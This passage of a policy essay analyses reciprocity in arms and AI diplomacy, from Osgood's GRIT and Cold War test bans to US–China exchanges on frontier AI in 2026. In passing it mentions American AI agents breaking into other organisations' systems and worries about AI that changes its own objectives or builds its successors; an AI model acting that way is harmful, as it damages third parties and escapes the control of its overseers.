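The percentages in these studies are specific to their scenarios, so there is no reason to expect 69% of Americans to approve of opening two laboratories in return for four. Resentment of partial responses is more likely to carry over to AI, because people there have more reasons to think they have received one. Each side is likely to undervalue the other's measures, so a response honestly meant as a full match can look like half of one. In the tariff experiment, the public whose country had moved first reacted to a half-sized response much as it did to no response.

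A government could protect itself against this by giving slightly more than it thinks it received. The tariff results suggest that doing so might cause little political harm at home, but the harm to security could be much greater. A government can reimpose an extra $50 billion of tariffs after lifting them, but it can't recover any secrets that leak when it opens two extra laboratories to evaluators. A larger response therefore suits measures that reveal little, such as reports of accidents, better than access to the most advanced models.

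It is also unclear how much public opinion would matter. Tariffs raise prices and make news, while few voters would notice a change in the rules for evaluating models, so public opinion would constrain officials less. There is evidence that politicians pay attention to public opinion on foreign policy when they know it. Quek and Yeung cite an experiment in which Israeli legislators were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and another in which British members of parliament moved towards the public's view after seeing a poll. In 2018 China's government asked for public comments on how to respond to American tariffs, and it later cited public support for its retaliation. But the American officials in Lin and Ralston's survey were harder to reassure about China than other groups, and officials like them might dismiss a response that the public would accept as matching.

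The AI race game is a poor guide to how often governments would choose danger. Its players could earn a bonus of at most £5, more than half of them came from South Africa or Poland, and each saw the other's choice after every round. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas a disaster with frontier AI could harm both countries. Leaders might be more careful than the players because the danger is shared, or less careful because the prize is larger. The game does support the modest claim that people are more likely to be careful when they see a rival being careful, which is consistent with tit-for-tat. Players had only two moves, so the game can't show what effect a half-measure would have.

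Governments can avoid some of these difficulties by making concessions at the same time. When the United States and China eased their trade war in May 2025, they announced the tariff reductions in a joint statement from Geneva, so neither had to make an offer and wait to see how much the other would offer in return. A government that prefers to move first on AI could get part of this benefit by saying in advance what it would accept as a match, for example evaluators in every laboratory with more than a certain number of chips. The rival might reject that standard, but the two sides would then argue about it before either public decided it had been cheated.

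## Unilateral restraint and its answers in the Cold War

Several times during the Cold War, a government gave up a weapon, a series of tests or part of its army without a treaty, then waited to see what its rival would do. These cases involve weapons, not AI, but they show how governments behaved when the stakes were far higher than in any survey or laboratory game.

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, devised the best-known plan for starting such an exchange, called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction). Osgood thought that every hostile move provoked a hostile reply, which confirmed each side's worst image of the other, but that governments this reactive might respond to friendly moves too. In a talk reported by a Harvard student newspaper in *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he gave the example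 of an exchange over spy planes earlier that year. The Soviet Union made a gesture over an American RB-47 it had shot down, President Kennedy repeated that U-2 flights had stopped, and editorials in both countries began to portray the other side differently.

### Osgood's rules

Osgood set out his plan in a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes six of its ground rules. Together with the safeguards that Osgood later stressed, they amount to this procedure:

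1. Announce each step publicly before taking it, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
2. Invite the rival to reply in some form, but do not demand a reply.
3. Carry out the step on schedule and keep taking steps for a considerable time, even if the rival does nothing or a quarrel breaks out elsewhere.
4. Take bigger risks only as the rival reciprocates.
5. Vary the steps by place and subject, including science, culture and law as well as arms, so that the rival cannot predict the next one.
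6. Keep the means of defence, above all the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Osgood suggested withdrawing from some foreign bases, or changing the American early warning system so that it also warned the Soviet Union of an American attack. A country planning to strike first would not want to give that warning. Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that by 1980 Osgood had expanded the list to ten criteria and put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side cheated.

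The steps must be small enough to reverse safely but large enough to convince a suspicious rival, as Matthew Bunn put it in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013). Kydd's model gives this trade-off a mathematical form. Osgood also required the initiator to be sincere, because he thought others would soon see through a pretence. But an exploiter could follow every rule while biding its time. Bidgood cites Nicholas Wheeler's related objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who was trustworthy on small matters will be trustworthy on larger ones.

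### Why GRIT does not wait for an answer

Tit-for-tat can preserve cooperation but cannot start it between two states that are already racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, if each state copies the other's last move, both keep racing and get 1 point a round. If one shows restraint for a single round and then goes back to copying, they take turns racing. If it instead continues its restraint for a second round without waiting for an answer, as GRIT requires, the race ends. The other state copies the first restrained move in that second round, and both get 3 points a round from then on.

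Over ten rounds, two rounds of unconditional restraint raise the initiator's payoff by 17 against a rival playing tit-for-tat and lower it by 2 against a rival that always races. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival is playing tit-for-tat exceeds about 11%. If the rival takes four rounds to respond, the initiator has to hold back for five, and the threshold rises to 38%. This makes GRIT much riskier with governments that respond slowly, even if they mean well.

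GRIT allows retaliation. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, Lindskold (1979) tested a version in which the computerised player communicated its conciliatory strategy but sometimes retaliated.

Laboratory comparisons with tit-for-tat have given mixed results. In *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz, 1991), 80 people played an arms-race game against a simulated opponent. They cooperated more when it followed GRIT than when it followed tit-for-tat, and most when it combined GRIT with communication. However, *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) reports that in a 1971 experiment by Wilson, tit-for-tat drew more cooperation than two variants that stopped retaliating after two or three rounds. These variants lacked GRIT's announced programme of concessions, which may explain the difference,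 since people may take an opponent's unexplained decision to stop retaliating for weakness.

### Five cases

The table compares five well-known acts of restraint. The first, second and fifth were American, and the other two were Soviet.

| Step | What it cost | What the rival could see | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | Little, since the last American test of this kind was in 1962 | Any new test, from its fallout | A hotline within days and a test ban treaty within two months |
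| Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Weapons of doubtful military value | Closed American facilities, but not proof that secret work had ended | A treaty in 1972, and a large secret Soviet programme |
| Gorbachev's halt to all nuclear tests, 1985–87 | About 18 months of testing while the United States continued | No tremors from test sites, although very small tests might escape notice | No American halt, but an invitation to observe an American test |
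| Gorbachev's troop cuts, 1988 | 500,000 troops and thousands of tanks | Units leaving Eastern Europe | No immediate match; an American proposal in 1989 and a treaty in 1990 |
| Bush's cuts to short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Thousands of warheads with little remaining use | Some withdrawals, but no inspections | Similar Soviet pledges eight days later, and later doubts about compliance |

#### Kennedy's test halt

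Kennedy announced a halt to atmospheric nuclear tests at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It would last as long as other countries also refrained, according to the introduction to *JFK's Peace Speech* (1963). The journalist Norman Cousins had visited the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that April and found him frustrated by Kennedy's tepid response to his overtures. Kennedy asked Cousins how to convince Khrushchev of his sincerity, and Cousins suggested a speech and wrote a draft. As American University recounts, Kennedy's advisers built on this draft without consulting the CIA, the State Department or the military chiefs, which kept sceptical officials from diluting the message.

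Khrushchev was impressed by how openly Kennedy had spoken, according to the Wilson Center. Five days later he ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, Clinton St. Quarterly reports. In the months after the Partial Test Ban Treaty, both governments announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons, as well as modest troop withdrawals in Central Europe. Russia Matters notes that they did not negotiate these steps in detail. The steps' importance was mostly psychological rather than strategic, and neither side limited its later options. The treaty allowed both to continue testing underground.

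The United States ended the exchange. *The Kennedy Experiment*, by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, gives three reasons: hopes had risen too high, allies such as West Germany objected, and an election was approaching. The Soviet Union had also begun to offer its own initiatives. Washington had to reciprocate them or damage the new mood, and it risked losing control of the process.

Whether Kennedy was following Osgood is disputed. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew the book, and Bidgood found it listed in Kennedy's papers, which record that someone in Michigan sent in a copy. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had not heard of GRIT until shortly before the 1987 article, and said that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The exchange is evidence that a first step can draw a reply, but weaker evidence for the rest of Osgood's procedure.

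#### Biological weapons

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited research to defence. Nixon gave up little, because the United States could already deter attacks with nuclear weapons and had good reason to discourage smaller countries from acquiring a cheap alternative. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but does not provide for routine inspections.

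The Soviet government then expanded its secret biological weapons programme, much of it under an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention.

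American restraint may not have convinced the people running the Soviet programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was cheating too. The American step was genuine, but Soviet officials could not check that it was complete, and the United States could not check the Soviet reply. For years, the Soviet signature on a treaty was mistaken for a matching response.

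#### Gorbachev's test halt and the Joint Verification Experiment

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended the halt several times. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt. American officials argued that the Soviet Union had just finished an intensive series of tests, that the United States needed to test its new weapons, and that nobody could adequately verify a ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

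Gorbachev's test halt was not a pure test of Osgood's rules, although it looks like a failure of GRIT because he persisted for a year and a half without a reply. In March 1986 he said that the halt would last until the next American test, and the political scientist Alexander George judged the whole measure too conditional to count as a GRIT initiative. Kennedy's halt had a condition too. Horowitz's *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965) sets an even stricter standard, under which a genuine initiative comes with no demand for reciprocal action before or after it.

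The United States did respond on verification. On the day Gorbachev announced the halt, President Ronald Reagan invited Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada. Three years later, this idea led to the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American underground explosion in August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one that September. The Americans preferred to bury a cable near the bomb and calculate the bomb's power from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable, while the Soviets preferred seismometers, which work from far away. The experiment tested both methods and prepared the way for new inspection rules, which allowed both countries to ratify a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons.

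#### Troop cuts and short-range nuclear weapons

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. No other step in the table gave up as much military strength. Western governments welcomed the cuts but did not match them. The following May, President George H. W. Bush proposed equal limits on American and Soviet troops in Europe. To meet them, the Soviet Union would have had to withdraw about ten times as many troops as the United States. The two alliances signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in November 1990.

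The 1991 exchange was much faster. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships, and he invited Moscow to do the same. Gorbachev made similar pledges on 5 October and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Bidgood counts Bush's policy as an application of GRIT. The pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, included no inspections. By 2004 American officials were saying publicly that Russia had not fully kept its pledges, which Russia disputed. Outsiders cannot settle the argument, because neither country declared how many of these weapons it had.

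#### Cost and speed

Kennedy and Bush gave up things they hardly needed and received an answer within days, while Gorbachev made larger sacrifices and waited months or years. This is consistent with the theory of costly signals, which explains what a rival should believe, not whether it will want to reciprocate. In 1963 and 1991, Soviet leaders had their own reasons to take the same step. In 1985, American officials wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons, so even complete confidence in Gorbachev might not have changed their decision. These five famous cases are also a poor sample, because historians remember dramatic gestures better than those that got no answer.

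### Measuring reciprocity across four decades

Event data provide a broader sample. Researchers go through newspapers and news digests, record each public act by one state towards another, and score it for cooperation or hostility. A state's net cooperation in a month is the total score of its cooperative acts minus the total score of its hostile ones.

*Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman 1990) used three sets of event data to study relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1948 and 1989. Its main method, vector autoregression, predicts each state's behaviour from the past behaviour of all three. If Soviet cooperation tends to rise after American cooperation by more than past Soviet behaviour would predict, this is evidence of reciprocity.

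Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity between each pair of the three states, and none of the three became more cooperative after receiving hostile treatment. Each state's behaviour also depended heavily on habit. Their later article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), described this behaviour as a fairly stable mix of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity. Replies were smaller than the acts that prompted them, and Goldstein built a formal model around this finding in *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995). According to Crescenzi and colleagues, he concluded that partial reciprocity works nearly as well as full reciprocity in most situations like the prisoner's dilemma, provided the states care enough about the future.

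Goldstein and Freeman also used their estimates to simulate different strategies. The most effective was a progressive form of GRIT, in which a state keeps increasing its cooperation. But the simulation assumes that the rival goes on reacting as it did in the past. A rival that realised it would keep receiving concessions might stop cooperating in return.

Rajmaira and Ward (1990) challenged these findings, reporting little sign that the three powers reacted to each other's recent moves. In their analysis, each pair of states had a usual level of cooperation, and relations drifted back to it after a crisis or a friendly gesture. Reciprocity worked as a long-term norm that changed slowly. If they are right, a single gesture has little lasting effect, and governments should judge a policy of restraint over years.

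Lebovic (2003), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, asked how much hostility each superpower would tolerate before it retaliated. Both let some hostile acts pass, especially after a period of cooperation. The United States did this much more often. This gives some support to Osgood's hope that a record of cooperation makes later quarrels less dangerous. But Lebovic attributes the American tolerance mainly to power, since a dominant state can safely ignore small challenges.

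Event data are also less precise than the statistics suggest. For 1979 to 1989, the correlation between two major data sets was only 0.52 for Soviet net cooperation and 0.61 for American. Because the researchers relied on public reports, they could record the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention as cooperation but not the secret programme that violated it.

Goldstein and Freeman argued, too optimistically, that the great powers had come so far towards cooperation that they would not return to major hostility. Even forty years of real reciprocity does not guarantee that relations will keep improving.

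### A new leader, economic strain or talks already under way

The strongest statistical challenge to GRIT concerns Gorbachev. *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying* (Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, 1993) used 504 months of event data, from 1948 to 1989, to test three explanations for the change in Soviet behaviour: Gorbachev's rise to power, his unilateral initiatives and American pressure.

Soviet net cooperation rose by about 35 points a month when Gorbachev took office in March 1985, and it stayed higher. Each extra point of American cooperation went with a rise of 0.24 points in Soviet cooperation, so American cooperation would have had to rise by about 145 points to produce the same change. No other change of Soviet leader had a permanent effect. The model worked almost as well when Schneider and colleagues moved the starting date back to December 1984, when Gorbachev was already chairing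 important meetings for his ailing predecessor, Konstantin Chernenko. The initiatives had no significant effect beyond that of the new leader.

This result counts against the claim that the initiatives explain the change in Soviet policy, but little can be inferred from it about whether they influenced the United States. In this test, Schneider and colleagues measured Soviet behaviour, whereas GRIT is supposed to change the rival's. They also looked for an effect only in the months when Gorbachev announced a step, although Osgood expected trust to build up gradually. Several of the 21 steps on their list were offers or proposals, such as a suggestion to freeze the number of warships in the Mediterranean, rather than actions.

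The evidence that American pressure worked is also mixed. Schneider and colleagues found no significant change in American behaviour when Reagan took office, because relations had already worsened under President Jimmy Carter. Soviet behaviour did follow American behaviour more closely under Reagan than in the 1970s. That could mean that pressure worked, or that both governments paid closer attention to each other.

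Economic strain is harder to test with monthly data because it builds up over decades. Condoleezza Rice argued that Gorbachev had few options and made a virtue of Soviet weakness. That weakness may explain why he wanted to spend less on arms. It also makes his troop cuts less informative about his intentions, since even a hostile leader might have needed the savings. But the economy was already in trouble under Chernenko, so strain alone cannot explain why policy changed suddenly in 1985. Schneider and colleagues point out that the Soviet leadership could have chosen somebody else.

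The most serious rival explanation for the Soviet response in 1963 is that a deal was already close. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on Kennedy's speech records that he used it to announce high-level talks in Moscow on a test ban, so the two governments had agreed to negotiate before Khrushchev could respond to the testing halt. Similarly, two months before Gorbachev took office, the American and Soviet foreign ministers had agreed to resume arms talks, and talks on conventional forces in Europe were due to begin soon after his 1988 announcement.

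Even if these explanations are right, unilateral steps could still have played a smaller role. A new leader may take them, economic strain may make them attractive, and scheduled talks may give the rival a convenient way to reply. The historical record better supports the idea that a visible first step can speed up an agreement both sides already have reasons to want. It does not show that GRIT can create an interest in restraint where a rival has none.

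### Comparisons with the United States and China

In *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* (2025), Carla Freeman recommends a similar approach for Washington and Beijing. Each would begin with easy unilateral steps and move to harder ones if the other responded. She identifies three conditions that helped the Cold War superpowers but that the United States and China lack: rough military parity, the shared fear caused by the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a common threat (then China).

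Parity probably mattered less for a first step than for later treaties, because the United States had a large nuclear lead in 1963. Shared fright fits the record better, since Kennedy's speech came only eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Freeman also says that the superpowers kept the bargains they made, but the Soviet biological weapons programme is a major exception.

Freeman thinks the stronger country should usually move first, and notes that China has tended to wait for American initiatives in times of tension. In the two Cold War exchanges with the fastest replies, the stronger side did move first. Freeman believes American outreach also led to the tariff reductions of May 2025. But most of the less demanding steps Freeman proposes are weak signals, since they are little more than statements by leaders.

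AI is one of the hardest subjects on Freeman's list for the United States. Freeman rates the political risk of seeking an agreement on its military uses as high for Washington, where Congress supports export controls and critics might accuse the president of being soft on China. Freeman rates the risk to Beijing of joining talks as low. A Chinese offer to talk about military AI would therefore be weaker evidence of China's intentions than an American offer would be of America's.

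Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment as a case of rivals working together on ways to check an agreement. They consider research on verifying AI and shared technical protocols particularly suitable for such cooperation. Other safety research can be riskier to share. Some methods that make a model safer also make it more capable, and tests of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon may expose military secrets.

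## How governments have answered each other on frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

The diplomatic record on frontier AI is much thinner than the Cold War's. It covers three years and consists of a few declarations, three summits in 2026 and many press statements. When two governments take similar steps within days of each other, one may be responding to the other, or both may have wanted to take that step anyway.

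The best evidence that one government was responding to another is a statement that names the other's action, or a proposal from one that the other then accepts. Timing is weaker evidence, because a summit obliges both governments to announce something on the same day. If a government had strong domestic reasons to act, its action is hardly evidence of a response.

| First act | What came back | Type of response | Evidence of a link |
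|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The United States and China signed the same text | Joint step | Weak, since Britain convened the summit |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | No second round for over two years | Joint step, then no response | Unclear who let the talks lapse |
| American pledge of human control over nuclear weapons, 2022 | Joint statement by Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Matching | Moderate; an American official had asked for it |
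| Beijing summit, May 2026 | A shared phrase and plans for more talks | Joint step | Weak |
| Amodei's call for a slowdown, September 2026 | Refusals from Beijing and from Trump | Rejection | Strong |
| China's AI safety framework, September 2026 | No American measure | No response | None |
| American proposal for an incident alert system, September 2026 | Chinese agreement about a week later | Joint step | Strong |
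| American chip rule, 16 November 2026 | A threat, then a warm welcome for Trump | Threatened countermeasure, then softening in tone | Strong for the threat, moderate for the welcome |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November 2026 | Spoken understandings on human control and "joint guardrails" | Joint step | Weak |
| Delays that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed, 30 November 2026 | Refusal by Chinese advisers, 2 December | Rejection | Strong, but no government spoke |

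One reply in the table matches the rival government's measure, but none partly matches or exceeds it. A reply can do either only if the measure has a definite size, and neither government has yet offered such a measure on frontier AI.

### Bletchley, Geneva and a late match on nuclear weapons

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, agreeing that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The signatories gave up almost nothing by signing, and staying out might have looked bad.

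American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva six months later. The talks apparently did not cover decisions on nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. No second round followed for more than two years, and neither government has publicly taken responsibility for the gap.

The November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi is more plausibly a response. The United States had already promised, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human in the loop for decisions on using nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. Xi did so six months later, and the official Chinese summary of the meeting echoed the American wording.

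Even so, China may have given up nothing. Xi has his own reasons to keep nuclear decisions in human hands, and China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first gives it less need for a machine that decides quickly. China also agreed to the easiest part of the American agenda. The Biden administration had spent months pressing for talks on nuclear arms themselves, and Asia Financial described official negotiations on them as stalled.

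### A shared phrase in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two countries would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Beijing also used. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two readouts and found that the governments meant different things by it. Washington was promoting a set of deals, while Beijing was setting out a doctrine for the whole relationship.

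Scholars also differed on what the summit did for AI. Fudan University (2026) thought it had given dialogue on AI a more pragmatic framework. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* found only uncertain promise in the new consultation channels.

There was also plenty of hostility between the US and China around the same time. *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (Axios, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. The Treasury imposed sanctions on Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, and Beijing ordered companies not to comply. Countermeasures like this are easy to recognise because their target is explicit. The order is as clear a case of one government responding to another as any in the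 table, though it had nothing to do with AI.

### A slowdown proposed by a company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for coordinated slowdowns in frontier AI. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed the call. Amodei paired it with continued chip controls and wanted the United States to keep its lead. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry replied within days, dismissing such proposals as fearmongering meant to preserve American technological supremacy. Trump also refused, because he thought that China wanted to stop American progress and that a slowdown would help it.

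China's new AI safety framework, published in the same month, drew no American measure in return.

The slowdown proposal was a weak signal to Beijing. Amodei could not commit the United States to anything, and after Trump refused, China had no American offer to accept. China's rejection is therefore poor evidence of how it would answer a similar proposal from the American government.

The terms would have been a problem even if Trump had endorsed them. If both countries halved their pace, the capability gap would stay the same, but China would need fourteen months to reach today's American level instead of the seven Finke estimates. Chip controls would make this take even longer. Fearon showed that an uneven bargain also gives the side with the worse terms more reason to cheat. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the leader slows and lets the follower catch up, whereas in Amodei's version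 the leader stays ahead.

The strongest part of the Chinese reading is that these terms would have suited an American government that wanted permanent dominance at least as well as one that wanted mutual restraint. This holds even if Amodei was sincere. Chinese scholars see the same design in official American policy. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, said in November that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly said much the same, calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times.

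Supporters of the proposal can reply that a lead makes a slowdown possible. A country seven months ahead can spend some of that time on safety and still be in front, while a country that is level will be afraid to pause at all. On this argument, chip controls protect the lead that makes caution possible. This may well be right about American politics, but an American lead gives China no reason to slow down unless China already fears a loss of control so much that it would accept second place to avoid one.

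### Six weeks' delay and an answer from Hong Kong

In essays published on 30 November, Amodei and Altman disclosed that their companies had slowed their own work, which was a better reply to the charge of bad faith than words alone. For its next frontier model, Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed down "at a real competitive cost". Amodei also proposed laws that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new AI capabilities and let an American safety body block unsafe jumps.

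Anthropic did give something up by waiting six weeks, which is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. The American lead would shrink much less, since other developers were free to carry on. Anthropic used the time to clean its training data, fix more than 18,000 internal security issues and protect the model's weights from theft. A company determined to stay ahead of China would want to do much of that too, especially after the White House had accused Chinese entities of stealing frontier AI. The proposed laws would be a clearer signal, because Beijing could attribute them to the American state.

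Gao Wen and Gong Ke answered two days later at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Gao, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount." Gong, who heads an institute that studies China's AI strategy, objected to letting a few chief executives set the pace and wanted evidence and market forces to decide it. His model was civil aviation, where companies meet strict safety rules while engineers keep innovating. Faisal describes the remarks as a direct response to the two essays, which makes this one of the best-documented replies in the record. But the exchange was between company heads and advisers, who could not bind a government.

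Gao and Gong rejected a limit on speed, but Gao accepted restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. Such systems are close to what advocates of a slowdown fear most, since much of the Hong Kong discussion concerned AI that builds its own successors. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University dean who moderated the panel, raised the difficulty that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries they had set. Restricting only dangerous systems requires somebody to recognise them before they are running, and much of the argument for slowing down is that nobody can do this reliably.

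### An incident channel that Washington proposed and Beijing accepted

The United States and China had more success with a smaller proposal. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that American officials suggested an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on the idea in talks the weekend before the summit. About a week later, both governments announced a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue. This is the firmest evidence that one government has answered the other on frontier AI, because an American proposal was followed by Chinese acceptance and two written confirmations.

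It is less clear what China was responding to. AI was one item in the summit's eight-point consensus, alongside tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and a new trade council, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reports a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces and a two-month extension of the trade truce. China may have wanted the AI channel itself, or accepted it as part of the wider deal. It also had a selfish reason to want one, since American AI agents had already broken into other organisations' systems and might break into China's.

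The two readouts were close but not identical.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American wording |
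| What counts as an incident | No definition | No definition |

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two texts side by side. The White House announced a shared decision about the name, while the Chinese foreign ministry, quoted by Mint, acknowledged only an American preference. The disagreement over the name matters little in itself, but the two governments could easily give similarly different accounts of an agreement on what counts as a reportable incident.

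By mid-November, the United States and China had not settled which incidents would warrant an alert. In comments to AFP carried by The Straits Times, fund manager Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash would qualify. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

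The two governments also disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson welcomed the dialogue on 28 September but said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI. Kratsios warned that such talks must not "drift toward global governance". China treats the bilateral talks as one part of a wider system that the United States has said it will not join.

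### The chip rule and the welcome at the airport

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to American chips outside China. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which Washington regards as likely places for buyers to divert them. The rule also covers foreign data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. Existing centres have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence. Some recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*.

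A good deal of computing power was at stake. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. It also reports that shares in the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8%, while those of the chipmaker SMIC rose by up to 9%. Investors apparently expected the rule to hurt companies that train models and help Chinese chipmakers.

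There is little sign that the rule responded to anything China had done on AI safety. The Commerce Department was under attack in Congress for letting chips through, and the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it to write the rule. *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Chen Hong, a scholar in Shanghai, blamed domestic pressure and rivalry between departments. The American evidence supports his explanation.

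Beijing still treated the rule as a broken promise. The Business Times described a tacit bargain that had kept the trade truce going, in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would allow exports of critical minerals. American officials had complained that Chinese rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly, so each side could believe that the other had broken the bargain first. Unwritten bargains are particularly prone to such disputes, and in this case the two sides had never agreed how many magnets would count as compliance.

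China first responded with a conditional threat. On 17 November, its commerce ministry asked for talks but warned, "If the US persists, China will take countermeasures," The Straits Times reported in *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China could retaliate by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled later that month.

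The next day Xi went to the airport to greet Trump with a hug, breaking nearly five decades of precedent. This was a softening response to a hostile act. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, gave a plausible motive for it in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. She thought Chinese officials could see that divisions inside the American government were driving the curbs, so they had reason to stay close to the president and stop the controls from spiralling. A forgiving state in a repeated game behaves like this when it thinks the other side's last move was not fully deliberate.

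*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes other analysts who were more sceptical. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thought Xi's aim was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". A hug is equally easy for a host who wants restraint and one who wants time to build more chips, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

The American side was equally hard to interpret. Bessent led the AI dialogue, and his department had directed the chip rule. Chinese officials could not attribute the safety talks to friendly Americans and the chip controls to hostile ones, because the same person was pushing both.

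Earlier American leniency on chips had also achieved little. The United States still allowed licensed sales of the H200, an Nvidia chip less powerful than the company's best, but Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders because China was trying to build its own supply. If so, China may value looser chip controls less than the United States supposes. A government that no longer wants the chips also has little to lose if sales stop.

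### Three accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation. The same day, Trump said the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super" and announced "joint guardrails".

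The three versions share the idea of human control but differ in scope. Xi's covers all AI and commits nobody to anything specific. Bessent's is more specific but concerns only military operations. Trump's could mean anything from a shared test to a limit on training. In its summary, China promised more cooperation on AI without explaining how, and left out the dispute over chips.

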